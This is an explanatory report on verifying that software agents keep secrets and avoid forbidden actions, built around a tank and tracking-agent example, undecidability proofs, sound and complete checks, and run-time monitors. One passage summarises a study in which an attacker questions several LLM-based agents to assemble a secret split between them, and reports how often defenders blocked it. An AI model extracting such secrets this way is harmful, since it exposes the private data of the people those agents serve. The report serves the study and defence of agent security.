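# Verifying data and action security in software agents: undecidability, incomplete beliefs and the conditions for guarantees

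## What does it mean to verify that a software agent is secure?

A software agent is a program that acts on its own for a person or an organisation and interacts with other programs. Some agents answer database queries, while others plan routes, watch the stock market or bid in auctions. Most have data or services that they should not provide to everyone. A route planner might be allowed to serve only paying customers, and a company's agent might be allowed to quote prices but not reveal costs. Verifying that such an agent is secure means proving that, whatever requests arrive, it will neither reveal protected data to a given recipient nor perform forbidden actions on that recipient's behalf. Testing a few hundred requests does not prove this, because an untested request could still cause a leak or a forbidden action.

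At the end of the 1990s, *Secure Agents*, by Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, formulated the problem mathematically. It proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent is secure. It also showed how an agent with only a rough model of the recipient can still guarantee that its answers reveal no secrets, provided the model errs in the right direction.

Bonatti and colleagues study a narrower problem than the phrase "agent security" suggests. Most researchers at the time worked on protecting computers from visiting programs, or visiting programs from their host computers. Bonatti and colleagues assume that other software checks identities and protects messages on the network. They study the leak that remains when that software works, in which a recipient with a genuine identity sends a permitted request and the truthful answer reveals too much.

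### Where the problem came from

The work grew out of IMPACT (Interactive Maryland Platform for Agents Collaborating Together), an international project led by the University of Maryland. A developer using IMPACT starts with existing software, such as a database, specifies the functions that other agents can call, and adds an "agent program", which is a set of rules for what the agent may, must and must not do. *The IMPACT Project* (University of Maryland) lists military command and control, supply chains, e-commerce and banking among the intended uses. *Data-Security in Heterogeneous Agent Systems* (Bonatti, Kraus and colleagues, 1998) addressed security, and *Impact* (Arisha, Ozcan and colleagues, 1999) later presented the platform to a wider readership.

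The university issued *Secure Agents* as a technical report in 1999. A 67-page journal version, *Secure agents* (2003), appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The funders included the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the running example is military. The journal version has only five citations in the citation database Scopus, compared with 88 for the article on the platform.

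### The tank and the tracking agent

Two tanks are on a mission, each carrying an agent that stores the tank's location, bearing and speed. A command centre gives the tanks their orders and is allowed to know everything about them. A tracking agent looks after supplies. It may ask how much fuel and ammunition a tank has left and whether any parts need repair, and it may order repairs. It is not allowed to learn a tank's current location or to change the tank's speed or route.

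The obvious safeguard, a filter that stops any message containing the tank's current location, can fail because the tracking agent may infer the location from other facts. Speed and bearing are not secret, and an old position need not be secret either. Suppose the tracking agent knows that the tank has driven due east at a steady 40 km/h for half an hour. If the tank then reports where it stood thirty minutes ago, the agent can calculate that it is now 20 km east of that position, even though no message contained its current location.

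From here on, the agent *a* (the tank) holds the data and services, and the recipient *b* (the tracking agent) sends requests and receives answers. Defining exactly when *a* has leaked something to *b* requires a way to describe what each of them has done, what it stores and what it can work out.

### History, state and consequence relation

An agent's history is the sequence of messages and actions it has been part of. A message has a sender, a receiver and a body, which is either a request or an answer. An action comes with the name of the agent that asked for it; if an agent acts for its own purposes, that name is its own. A short stretch of the tank's history might run like this:

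1. The command centre asks the tank to change its speed.
2. The tank sets its speed to 55 km/h, on the command centre's behalf.
3. The command centre asks for the tank's location.
4. The tank answers with the coordinates (50, 20, 40).

Many sequences have the right form but can never happen, because the agent's code does not lead to them or because another agent would never send a message they include. For example, if the tank writes only in response to requests, any history in which it writes without one is impossible. A proof of security has to cover all the *possible* histories, and there may be infinitely many.

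Two agents in conversation also have different histories. The tank and the tracking agent both have a record of the messages between them, but the tank has no record of what the command centre told the tracking agent, which could be the location itself.

An agent's state is the set of facts it stores at a given moment. In IMPACT, each fact records that a particular function call returns a particular value. The tank's state might consist of three facts: its location is (5, 5), its speed is 25 and its bearing is 120. Starting from what the agent stored when it was deployed, the history determines the state, so Bonatti and colleagues treat the state as a function of the history.

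An agent can use facts it infers as well as facts it stores. The consequence relation, written Cn, gives every fact an agent can infer from its stored facts. Suppose the tracking agent stores the fact that the tank is low on fuel, and reasons that a tank low on fuel must be at the support centre, whose coordinates it has. The tank's location is then among the consequences of the agent's stored facts, although nobody has sent it that location.

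Formally, Cn takes a set of facts X and returns a set of facts, subject to two conditions:

- Cn(X) ⊇ X: whatever an agent stores, it can also infer.
- Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X): drawing conclusions from the conclusions adds nothing new.

These conditions deliberately leave much open. The agent's inferences need not be logically valid, since it may act on what is merely plausible, as in the fuel example. They also need not include everything that follows logically, since reasoning takes time and memory. The conditions also allow new facts to remove conclusions, so the tracking agent may drop its guess about the tank when it learns that the support centre has closed. Bonatti and colleagues also have in mind agents that stop after a bounded number of inference steps. The condition Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X) fits those agents badly, because an agent that stops after ten steps could often draw more conclusions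 by starting again from those it had reached.

### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

The result that no algorithm can check every agent rests on computability theory, which dates from the 1930s. Its basic objects are yes-or-no problems with infinitely many cases, such as whether a given number is prime or whether a given program ever stops. Such a problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer in every case, and undecidable if no algorithm does.

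The usual formal definition of "algorithm" is based on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Given enough time, it can compute anything that any other general model of computation can.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. The answer is sometimes obvious, but it can be hard to find. *Computability and Complexity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For over three centuries no mathematician could tell whether such a machine would halt, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it never does.

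One hard case does not make a problem undecidable, however. That takes a proof, and this one is short. Suppose there were a procedure H that always reported correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Use H to build a new program q, which takes any program p as its input and works as follows:

1. Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is p itself.
2. If H reports that it does, go into an endless loop.
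3. If H reports that it does not, stop at once.

When q runs with q as its input, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". H is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) accept the credit only with a qualification in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Turing proved that several problems are undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, which is equivalent to the halting problem. However, his paper does not use the word "halt", and he designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem" in print.

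Some undecidable properties can still be confirmed when they hold. A property is confirmable (technically, "recursively enumerable" or "semi-decidable") if some procedure eventually outputs yes whenever the property holds and never outputs yes when it doesn't, though in that case it may run forever. Halting is confirmable, because one can run the program and output yes if it stops. Running forever is not confirmable. If it were, one could run the two procedures side by side until one of them output yes, which would decide the halting problem, and that is impossible. This matters for security because "this agent never reveals the location" looks much more like "this program never halts" than like "this program halts".

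Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. A reduction is an algorithm that turns every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. One example is Turing's printing problem, which is to decide whether a program ever prints a given symbol, such as an asterisk. We can alter any program so that it prints an asterisk only when it finishes. The altered program then prints an asterisk exactly if the original halts. An algorithm that decided whether programs print asterisks could therefore be used to decide whether programs halt, which no algorithm can do. The reduction must translate the problem already known to be undecidable into the new one. Translating printing questions into halting questions would show only that printing is no harder than halting. Bonatti and colleagues use the same method on agents, with a secret in place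 of the asterisk.

### Sound checks and complete checks

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can give the right answer for every program, but it is still possible to get the right answer for a particular program or a large class of programs. In *Soundness and Completeness*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer points out that termination analysers give correct answers for very large classes of programs in practice, particularly when the programmer supplies hints.

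So a check can be useful without being a full decision algorithm, but it matters which errors it makes. A check is sound if it never passes an insecure agent or answer, and complete if it never rejects a secure one. Meyer illustrates the difference with a bank that screens card payments for fraud. The screening is unsound if it lets a fraudulent payment through and incomplete if it blocks an honest customer abroad. He adds that the two terms are swapped for someone who cares only that honest payments go through, so it is best to define a violation at the outset. In this report, a violation is always an insecure agent or answer.

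A check is trivially sound if it rejects everything and trivially complete if it passes everything. The tank could protect its location by answering nobody, and Bonatti and colleagues list silence among the ways to be secure, but they call it very uncooperative. The tank would be withholding its speed from a tracking agent that is entitled to it. For an undecidable property, no check that always finishes can be both sound and complete, because it would be an algorithm that decides the property, and no such algorithm exists.

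Meyer would usually give up some completeness, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. But he reports from experience with program analysers that people stop using a tool when its useful warnings are hard to find among irrelevant ones, and he proposes measuring the share of rejections that are justified. If a check blocks fifty of the tank's answers and ten of them would have leaked something, that share is 20 per cent. The check may be sound, but the crew would still be tempted to switch it off.

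### Before deployment or at run time

A developer can also choose when to check an agent. A static check happens once, before deployment, and has to cover everything the agent might do, because an agent that passes needs no further checking. A dynamic check happens at run time, before each answer or action, and has to judge only that answer or action.

Bonatti and colleagues trace their undecidability results mainly to the impossibility of predicting what an agent will do. A dynamic check needs no prediction, since it inspects each outgoing message as the agent produces it. However, it slows the agent down, because every request has to wait for a check. A false alarm from a static check can keep a harmless agent out of service altogether, while one from a dynamic check blocks only a single answer. A developer can combine the two by using the static check to rule out leaks that the agent could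 never cause, so that the dynamic check only has to look for the rest. If none remain, the developer can turn the dynamic check off.

It is easy to check whether a message contains the tank's location. But inspecting the message is not enough to determine whether the tracking agent could work out the location, because that also depends on what the tracking agent already stores and how it reasons, neither of which the tank can observe.

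## When does an agent keep a secret or refuse an action?

A developer who wants the tank to keep secrets has to list them. Bonatti and colleagues represent the list as a set of facts for each possible recipient. Sec is the set of facts that *a* should keep from *b*. For the tank and the tracking agent, Sec contains "the tank's location now is x" for every location x, because the developer draws up the list before the mission and cannot know where the tank will be.

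The simplest requirement is that no answer contains a fact on the list. An answer is itself a set of facts, Ans, so every answer that *a* sends to *b* must satisfy

Ans ∩ Sec = ∅

A history is surface secure if all the answers to *b* satisfy this condition, and an agent is surface secure if all its possible histories are. A filter on outgoing messages can enforce it. Bonatti and colleagues describe it as the standard approach for databases and other software. They think it may be good enough against simple recipients, but it does not protect data from a recipient that reasons.

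### Secrets the recipient can work out

After a history h, the recipient stores some set of facts, State(h), and can infer everything in Cn(State(h)). The violated secrets are the facts among these that *a* should have kept from it:

Violated(h) = Cn(State(h)) ∩ Sec

Take the fuel example again, with the support centre at (50, 20, 40).

1. At the start the tracking agent stores nothing about the tank, so Violated is empty.
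2. It asks for the fuel level, and the tank answers that the level is low. The answer contains no location, so it is surface secure.
3. The tracking agent stores the answer. Its consequences now include "the tank's location now is (50, 20, 40)".
4. That fact is in Sec, so Violated has grown from the empty set to a set with one member.

If the tracking agent did not connect low fuel with the support centre, Violated would stay empty after the same answer.

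Read literally, the formula counts a secret as violated even when the tracking agent guesses the wrong location, because Sec contains every possible location. A tank's answer can therefore violate a secret without revealing where the tank really is. In the fuel example, Bonatti and colleagues add the proviso that the tank really is at the support centre, but their general definition doesn't include it.

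### Why a silent agent fails the obvious rule

Requiring that *b* can never infer a secret, so that Violated(h) = ∅ for every possible history h of *b*, is too strong, because the agent with the secret cannot meet this requirement just by keeping quiet. If the command centre tells the tracking agent where the tank is, Violated is no longer empty. The tank has then broken the rule even if it has never answered a message, because the tank's answers are not part of the formula.

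Bonatti and colleagues avoid this paradox by making each agent *a* responsible only for whether its own answers add to the secrets that another agent *b* can infer. To state this exactly, they need a way to match the two agents' records of the same events. Two histories are compatible for *a* and *b* if they contain the same messages between *a* and *b* in the same order. They may differ in everything else, including what the command centre has told the tracking agent.

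Write h·e for a history h followed by one more event e. Now take any possible history of *a* and any answer e in it that *a* sends to *b*. The history is data secure if, for every possible history h·e of *b* that ends with this answer and is compatible with *a*'s history up to the same point,

Violated(h·e) ⊆ Violated(h)

In words, *b* can infer no secrets after the answer that it couldn't already infer before. An agent is data secure if all its possible histories are. A silent agent is always data secure because it gives no answers to test.

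The word "every" covers whatever *b* may have done before the answer arrived, including asking other agents. If the command centre has already told the tracking agent the tank's location in every possible history in which the tracking agent asks about fuel, the tank can say that it is low on fuel, because its answer reveals nothing new. If the command centre has not yet done so in even one of these histories, the tank is insecure.

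The definition also allows the set of violated secrets to shrink. This happens if the tank persuades the tracking agent that a location the agent had correctly inferred is wrong. Bonatti and colleagues think this is desirable but may be hard to do.

### Surface security and data security compared

Surface security and data security do not imply each other. The fuel answer is surface secure but not data secure. For the opposite case, Bonatti and colleagues consider an agent that sends a secret only when the recipient already knows it, a behavior they associate with double-crossers. Its answers contain secrets, so it is not surface secure, but they never add to what the recipient can infer. Four variants of the tank's answer cover all combinations of the two properties. In each row, the middle column describes every possible history of the tracking agent up to the answer.

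| The tank's answer | What the tracking agent could already infer | Surface secure | Data secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel is low | Nothing about the location | Yes | No |
| Fuel is low | The location, from the command centre | Yes | Yes |
| The location | The location, from the command centre | No | Yes |
| The location | Nothing about the location | No | No |

Surface security is much easier to check, so it is useful to know when it suffices. Theorem 5.1 of *Secure Agents* gives two conditions on the recipient:

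- Cn(X) = X: the recipient infers nothing beyond what it stores.
- State(h·e) = State(h) ∪ Ans: when an answer arrives, the recipient adds the facts in it to its state and changes nothing else.

Under these conditions, every surface-secure history is also data secure. Suppose a surface-secure history is not data secure. Then some answer adds a secret f to the violated secrets. Since the recipient infers nothing, it must store f after the answer but not before. Its state grows only by the facts in the answer, so f must be in the answer. The answer therefore contains a secret, which contradicts the assumption that the history is surface secure.

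Both conditions are needed. The fuel example breaks the condition on inference. A tracking agent could break the other condition without drawing any conclusions, if it reacted to a low-fuel report by looking up the tank's position in a logistics database and storing the result. Its state would then grow by more than the answer, and a surface-secure reply would have led to a new violated secret.

The converse of the theorem fails, because the double-crosser is data secure but not surface secure. The two properties coincide if the recipient also starts with an empty state and stores only *a*'s answers, since it then cannot know a secret before *a* reveals it. Bonatti and colleagues prove this for a system of two agents (Proposition 5.2) and later use it to extend the undecidability of surface security to data security.

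### How much might the recipient already know?

Data security becomes harder to satisfy as the range of histories the recipient might have had grows. If that range is unlimited, hardly any useful answer satisfies it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* a result of this kind for databases that publish statistics. They examined Dalenius's 1977 goal that access to such a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. In their example, a database lists average heights by nationality, and someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The hint alone reveals relatively little about her height, but that person can calculate it exactly by looking up the average, even though the average is not about her.

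In Dwork and Naor's proof, the worst-case hint is a secret from the database, encrypted with a key computed from the database's own useful answers. The hint looks random until a recipient uses those answers to decrypt it. Under mild technical assumptions, such a hint exists for any database that gives useful answers. Dwork and Naor concede that an adversary who holds exactly this hint is arguably contrived, but they conclude that a useful database cannot prevent every disclosure, although they note that one that outputs nothing can.

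The same argument applies to the tank and any harmless fact that the tracking agent does not yet know, such as "three rounds left". If in some possible history the tracking agent has received the rule "if it has three rounds left, it is at (50, 20, 40)" and can apply it, then reporting the ammunition violates data security. A developer who cannot exclude any such history has to stop the tank from reporting anything the tracking agent does not already know. A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on what the recipient may have heard.

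A related objection is that whether an agent is judged secure depends on matters outside its control. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) argues that a definition of privacy for a person's data cannot depend on background information that the database does not control. For example, if everybody knows that Alice eats a lot of chocolate, and an anonymised database links chocolate to heart attacks, then the database reveals that Alice may be at risk, even if she is not in it. Data security, however, does depend on such information. If the command centre stops telling the tracking agent where the tank is, a tank that was secure can become insecure without any change to its own program.

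Differential privacy, the definition that Dwork and Naor recommend instead, removes this dependence. It requires an algorithm to produce almost the same distribution of outputs when one person's entry in the data changes. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, give the example of a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. The definition limits the effect of Ada's own entry on the result, but the result may still be informative about her because Byron's entry is evidence about her too. Bonatti and colleagues similarly hold the tank responsible only for the effect of its own messages, not for everything the tracking agent comes to know. But differential privacy suits statistics about many people. A single tank that applied it to its position would have to give almost the same answers wherever it was, so even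 a report of an old position would be nearly useless.

### Forbidden actions

For actions, the developer lists the sequences of actions that *a* must not perform on *b*'s behalf. A sequence may be a single action. For the tracking agent, the list includes setting the tank's speed and moving the tank to a new place. Let Done(h) be the sequence of actions in *a*'s history h that *a* performed for *b*. The history is action secure if Done(h) contains no sequence on the list, and the agent is action secure if all its possible histories are. For example, the tank may set its speed to 55 km/h for the command centre but not for the tracking agent.

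The list names actions, not their effects. Bonatti and colleagues considered extending a ban on one sequence to every equivalent sequence, but decided against it. It can be right to allow one sequence and forbid another with the same result. On ordinary computer systems, for example, a user may write to another user's mailbox only through an approved e-mail program, and the system forbids making the same change through separate open, write and close operations. A developer who wants to ban an effect therefore has to list every way of producing it. In C, for instance, two differently named functions can print the same text on the screen, and a ban on one leaves the other available.

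The definition also leaves unclear whether the forbidden actions must be consecutive. If they must, a recipient could get round a ban on "unlock, then open" by requesting something harmless in between. It is safer to read the ban as applying whatever actions come in between.

An agent can check action security, like surface security, without a model of the recipient. The tank's history records every action it took and for whom, so the tank can check this record without knowing what the tracking agent stores or how it reasons. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, draws a distinction that explains why data security is different. Some properties require only that nothing bad happens in any run of a system, so each run can be checked separately. Properties about what an agent knows require comparing each run with every other possible run. Pucella adds that checking these knowledge properties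 tends to take a lot of computation, and that practical tools often check a simpler property of the first kind instead. Surface security is one of these simpler properties.

### Degrees of cooperation

An agent can withhold information and still answer a request. In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, a command centre receives a tank's request for a safe route and sends only one waypoint, although the tank is entitled to the whole route.

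To compare such behaviour, they assume that the developer ranks *a*'s histories from less to more cooperative. If the command centre asks the tank for its status, a history in which the tank reports its location and fuel level ranks above one in which it reports only its location. The ranking is partial, so if one history contains the tank's speed and another its ammunition, the developer need not decide which is more helpful. Bonatti and colleagues give no general formula for balancing security and cooperation, because the right balance depends on the application. They aim to distort the agent's normal behaviour as little as security allows. Refusing can sometimes reveal a secret too.

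### A secret split between two informants

The verdicts on this case and the next two are this report's own. Bonatti and colleagues do not test their definitions this way, though one of their examples contains a split secret.

A real tracking agent could not locate a tank from its fuel level alone. Suppose it also needs the tank's region. The tank reports its fuel level, the command centre reports the region, and the agent can work out the location only from both facts together.

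If the region can arrive first, the tank's answer can complete the inference, so the tank is not data secure. If the fuel level can arrive first, the command centre is not data secure, provided that the location is on its own list of secrets. When both orders are possible, neither agent is data secure. If both then refuse to answer, the tracking agent gets neither fact, although either one alone would have been harmless.

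The opposite error, in which agents pass the test but a secret is still revealed, is more serious. Suppose the tank always reports its fuel level before the command centre reports the region, and the tank's location is not on the command centre's list of secrets. The tank's answer does not reveal the location, because the tracking agent still lacks the region. The command centre's answer does reveal it, but the command centre has no duty to hide it. Both agents are therefore data secure, even though the tracking agent knows where the tank is. This cannot happen if all informants have the same list, because the agent whose answer completes the inference then fails the test.

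Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how well agents built on large language models protect secrets whose parts are held by different agents. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match the numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of questions in each scenario, so the results are close to a worst case.

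With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, defenders based on two of the three models tested blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of sensitive queries. When the defenders also estimated what the attacker already knew and wanted, which is roughly what data security requires, they blocked 89 to 97 per cent. But legitimate users then succeeded in only 53 to 62 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 65 to 76 per cent under the lighter defences. Under another method, the defenders pooled their records of past questions and each had a veto. They blocked 86 to 90 per cent of sensitive queries, and users succeeded in 66 to 70 per cent of harmless tasks. Pooling probably helps because, as the tank example suggests, an agent that can see what the others have told the recipient has fewer possible histories to guard against.

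### A request routed through a third agent

The tracking agent may not change the tank's speed, but it can ask the command centre to do so. If the command centre passes the request on, the tank's history records the speed change as done for the command centre and not for the tracking agent, so the tank is action secure.

That verdict is right if the command centre considered the request and agreed with it, since giving such orders is its job, but wrong if the command centre forwards whatever it receives. The tank cannot tell which happened, because its record names only the immediate sender, so the responsibility has to lie with the command centre. Bonatti and colleagues seem to have foreseen this, since their list of things an agent must not do for *b* may include requests to other agents as well as actions. However, their definition of action security tests only the actions, and a request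 in their model has no place to record on whose behalf the sender makes it. The command centre could therefore forward the forbidden request and still be action secure. A simple repair is to treat sending a request as an action and record for whom the agent does it.

Companies that deploy agents face the same problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

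Data can also reach an agent indirectly, through another agent. The tracking agent asks the command centre for the tank's location, the command centre asks the tank, and the tank answers truthfully. Data security with respect to the tracking agent covers only answers sent to the tracking agent, so the tank satisfies it. Whether the secret is safe then depends on the command centre's list. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies longer chains, in which each agent passes on a processed version of what it received and an adversary sees only the last output. It attributes the loss of privacy to the interaction between the agents rather than to any one agent.

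One remedy is to attach the restriction to the data. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a design in which each piece of data carries a label specifying who may read it, and anything derived from that data inherits the restriction. Only those who may read both of two documents may read a result based on them. The tank's location would still carry its label when it reached the command centre, and a check there would stop it from going further. This works only if every agent along the way preserves and checks the labels.

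### An answer that makes a secret more probable

A secret is either violated or not, depending on whether the recipient can infer it, but much real leakage is a matter of degree. Suppose the tracking agent thinks the tank is equally likely to be in any of ten places, including the support centre, and an answer that fuel is low raises the probability of the support centre from 10 to 90 per cent. If the tracking agent draws only certain conclusions, Violated stays empty and the tank is data secure. If it accepts anything that is at least 80 per cent likely, the same answer violates the secret.

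Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, give a more extreme example of what yes-or-no definitions can miss. Bob types a word, chosen at random from a list of n words, and the system shows it on Alice's screen. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray disturbs the transmission and Alice sees a random word from the list instead. Alice can never rule out any word, so Bob keeps his secret in the yes-or-no sense. But once she sees a word, the probability that Bob typed it is

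1 − ((n − 1)/n) × ε

With a thousand words and a 1 per cent chance of a cosmic ray, that probability rises from 0.1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

Bonatti and colleagues can capture part of this, because they allow a recipient to infer what is merely plausible. A developer could assume that the tracking agent believes anything that is more than 95 per cent likely. But a series of answers could then raise the probability of a secret from 10 to 94 per cent without a violation. The tank could also confirm a rumour that the tracking agent already considered 96 per cent likely without a violation, although the confirmation removes the last doubt. Such a threshold also fits badly with the condition Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X), because once the agent treats a probable conclusion as certain, other conclusions may cross the threshold in turn.

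Halpern and O'Neill's probabilistic definition is far stricter. It requires the recipient to assign the same probability to each possible state of the other agent, whatever the recipient has observed. A tank could hardly report its fuel level under that rule, because fuel is nearly always some evidence of position. A developer who wants a rule between the two can keep the yes-or-no definition and add vaguer facts to the list of secrets, such as "the tank is probably at the support centre". The 90 per cent case would then be a violation if the tracking agent's consequence relation includes such conclusions.

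## Why can no program check every agent before deployment?

A static check runs before an agent has received any requests, so it has to cover every possible history of that agent. Sometimes this is easy. If no instruction in the tank's program sends anything to the tracking agent, searching the program text is enough to show that the tank reveals nothing to it. But Bonatti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every IMPACT agent. They begin with surface security, the simplest of their properties.

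### An agent that runs a Turing machine

Theorem 7.1 of *Secure Agents* states that no algorithm can decide, before deployment, whether an arbitrary IMPACT agent is surface secure. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. It turns any Turing machine M into an agent that sends a secret to the recipient if and only if M halts.

At each moment, M has some symbols on its tape, a head position and a control state, which is one of finitely many labels that determine what it does next. Together these make up its configuration. Each instruction has five parts, (s, v, v′, s′, m). If M is in control state s and reads the symbol v, it writes v′ in its place, changes to control state s′ and moves its head one cell in the direction m, left or right. The agent imitates M as follows:

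1. It stores M's configuration as data. Two variables hold the control state and the symbol under the head, and two lists hold the rest of the tape to the left and right.
2. For each instruction, the agent program has a rule: if the stored control state is s and the stored symbol is v, perform the action move(v′, s′, m). This action updates the stored configuration exactly as M would change its own.
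3. For each control state in which M halts, the agent program has another rule: if this is the stored control state, send f to *b*. Here f is a secret.

Suppose M starts at the left end of a row of three 1s and has two instructions. In the control state "scan", it moves right over every 1, and when it reads a blank, it changes to "done" and halts. The tank's program then has two rules for moving and one for sending its location to the tracking agent. After four moves, the stored control state is "done", and the tank sends its location. If the second instruction instead kept M in "scan" and moved it left when it read a blank, the head would go back and forth between the last 1 and the blank forever, and the tank would never send anything.

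No algorithm can decide surface security for every agent, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a machine halts, we could write an agent by copying each of the machine's instructions into a rule, then run the algorithm on that agent. The agent would be insecure if the machine halts and secure if it runs forever.

Bonatti and colleagues remark that the construction works with any data structure that can grow while the agent runs, and that an ordinary database package could hold the tape. Most useful agents have such a structure, so a developer could avoid the theorem only by giving it up. The same result holds for agents written in Java or for Aglets, a platform for mobile agents.

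### Knowing the recipient does not help

Data security also depends on what *b* stores and infers. The proof of Corollary 7.2 avoids this complication by using a recipient that starts with an empty state, stores only *a*'s answers and infers nothing. For such a recipient, data security is equivalent to surface security, so the agent is data secure exactly if M runs forever, and no algorithm can decide whether every given M does. The corollary also covers the version of data security in which *a* tests its answers against a model of *b*, because even with a perfect model of this recipient, deciding whether the agent is secure still requires deciding whether M halts.

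For action security, the proof of Theorem 7.3 involves no secrets. It replaces the rule that sends f with one that performs a forbidden action for *b*, so the tank changes its speed on the tracking agent's behalf if and only if M halts.

These proofs hold even when *b* is fully known. A developer who knows exactly what the tracking agent stores and how it reasons still has no general method for checking the tank. The difficulty comes from the tank's program, which fits Bonatti and colleagues' remark that the main obstacle is predicting what *a* will do.

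The result is unsurprising given a much older theorem. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In today's terms, a property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. Surface security is nontrivial because some agents have it and others do not. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide in general whether an access right can spread to someone who should not have it. Bonatti and colleagues add a proof that IMPACT's rules, combined with an ordinary data structure, are powerful enough for such a theorem to apply.

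### Which verdicts can a checker confirm?

Even if a property is undecidable, a program may still be able to confirm it whenever it holds. A checker that eventually approved every secure agent would be useful even if it ran forever on insecure ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines this possibility for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper must base every approval or rejection on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table gives the results for three requirements, with examples from the tank.

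| Requirement | Example | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The tank never changes its speed for the tracking agent | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | The tank sends the same messages whether or not it is at the support centre | No | No |
| Response | The tank eventually answers every request | No | No |

Safety in this sense is action security with a single forbidden action. One can confirm a violation by running the agent until it occurs. If the agent takes requests, the search has to try more and more sequences of requests for more and more steps, but it eventually finds any violation, because each one occurs after finitely many requests and steps. Compliance cannot always be confirmed, because the agent in the proof of Theorem 7.3 complies exactly if M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every M that runs forever. The same holds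 for surface security, with a forbidden message in place of a forbidden action.

Confidentiality compares two runs of the same program, one for each value of a secret. A program can violate it without ever publishing the secret, simply by behaving differently in the two cases. Two agents show why neither verdict is confirmable:

- The first runs M silently and, if M halts, reports whether the tank is at the support centre. It keeps the secret exactly if M runs forever, so compliance is not confirmable.
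- The second sends the message "ready" at once if the tank is elsewhere. If the tank is at the support centre, it runs M first and sends "ready" only if M halts. When M halts, the tracking agent receives the same message in both cases. When M runs forever, the silence reveals that the tank is at the centre. But however long an observer has waited, the message could still arrive, so this leak is not confirmable.

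The second example assumes that the observer sees which messages arrive and in what order, but not when. An observer with a clock might learn something from the delay even if M halts, so Pérez-Acle restricts the result to observers without clocks.

A silent agent is always data secure, so a developer who also wants cooperation has to add some response requirement, which is harder to verify than a ban. Suppose the tank answers request number n unless M halts within n steps. It answers every request exactly if M runs forever, so compliance is not confirmable. An agent that answers only after M has halted violates the requirement exactly if M runs forever, so violations are not confirmable either. Even a device that solved the halting problem would make only the safety requirement decidable, not the other two.

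Under Pérez-Acle's general criterion, compliance can be confirmed only if a finite record of visible events can establish it and nothing the program does later can undo it. An algorithm must also be able to list the possible records. The requirement "The tank contacts the command centre before it does anything else" meets this criterion because the first recorded event shows whether the tank complied. "The tank never contacts the tracking agent" fails because the next event could always be the forbidden one. Developers can sometimes replace a requirement that fails the criterion with one that meets it.

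A sound checker must fail to approve some safe programs, and at least one of them is hardly longer than the checker itself. Such a program, q, searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound checker can never accept such evidence, because q would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, q never does anything forbidden, and the checker never approves it. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was less than 950 characters longer than its checker. No checker approved the program built for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

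If the checker is sound, this argument is itself a proof that q is safe. A second checker that accepts the argument can approve q, but the same construction then produces another safe program that the second checker misses. Each checker therefore has its own gaps, but a developer can fill any particular one, so the construction never produces a safe program that is beyond all proof.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

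A monitor is a dynamic check that waits until an agent is about to do something forbidden and then intervenes. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which requirements such a mechanism can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and stops the program when necessary. They must meet three conditions:

- The requirement judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
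- Once a run has violated the requirement, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Access control meets all three conditions. A ban on information flow fails the first, because telling whether a message depends on a secret requires knowing what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A requirement that everyone eventually gets access to a resource fails the third, because anyone still waiting could get access later.

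Schneider describes such monitors as automata. To enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, an automaton needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It changes to the second when the program reads a file and stays there. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. A ban on "unlock, then open" works the same way, because after the unlocking the automaton's state still records it, whatever happens before the opening.

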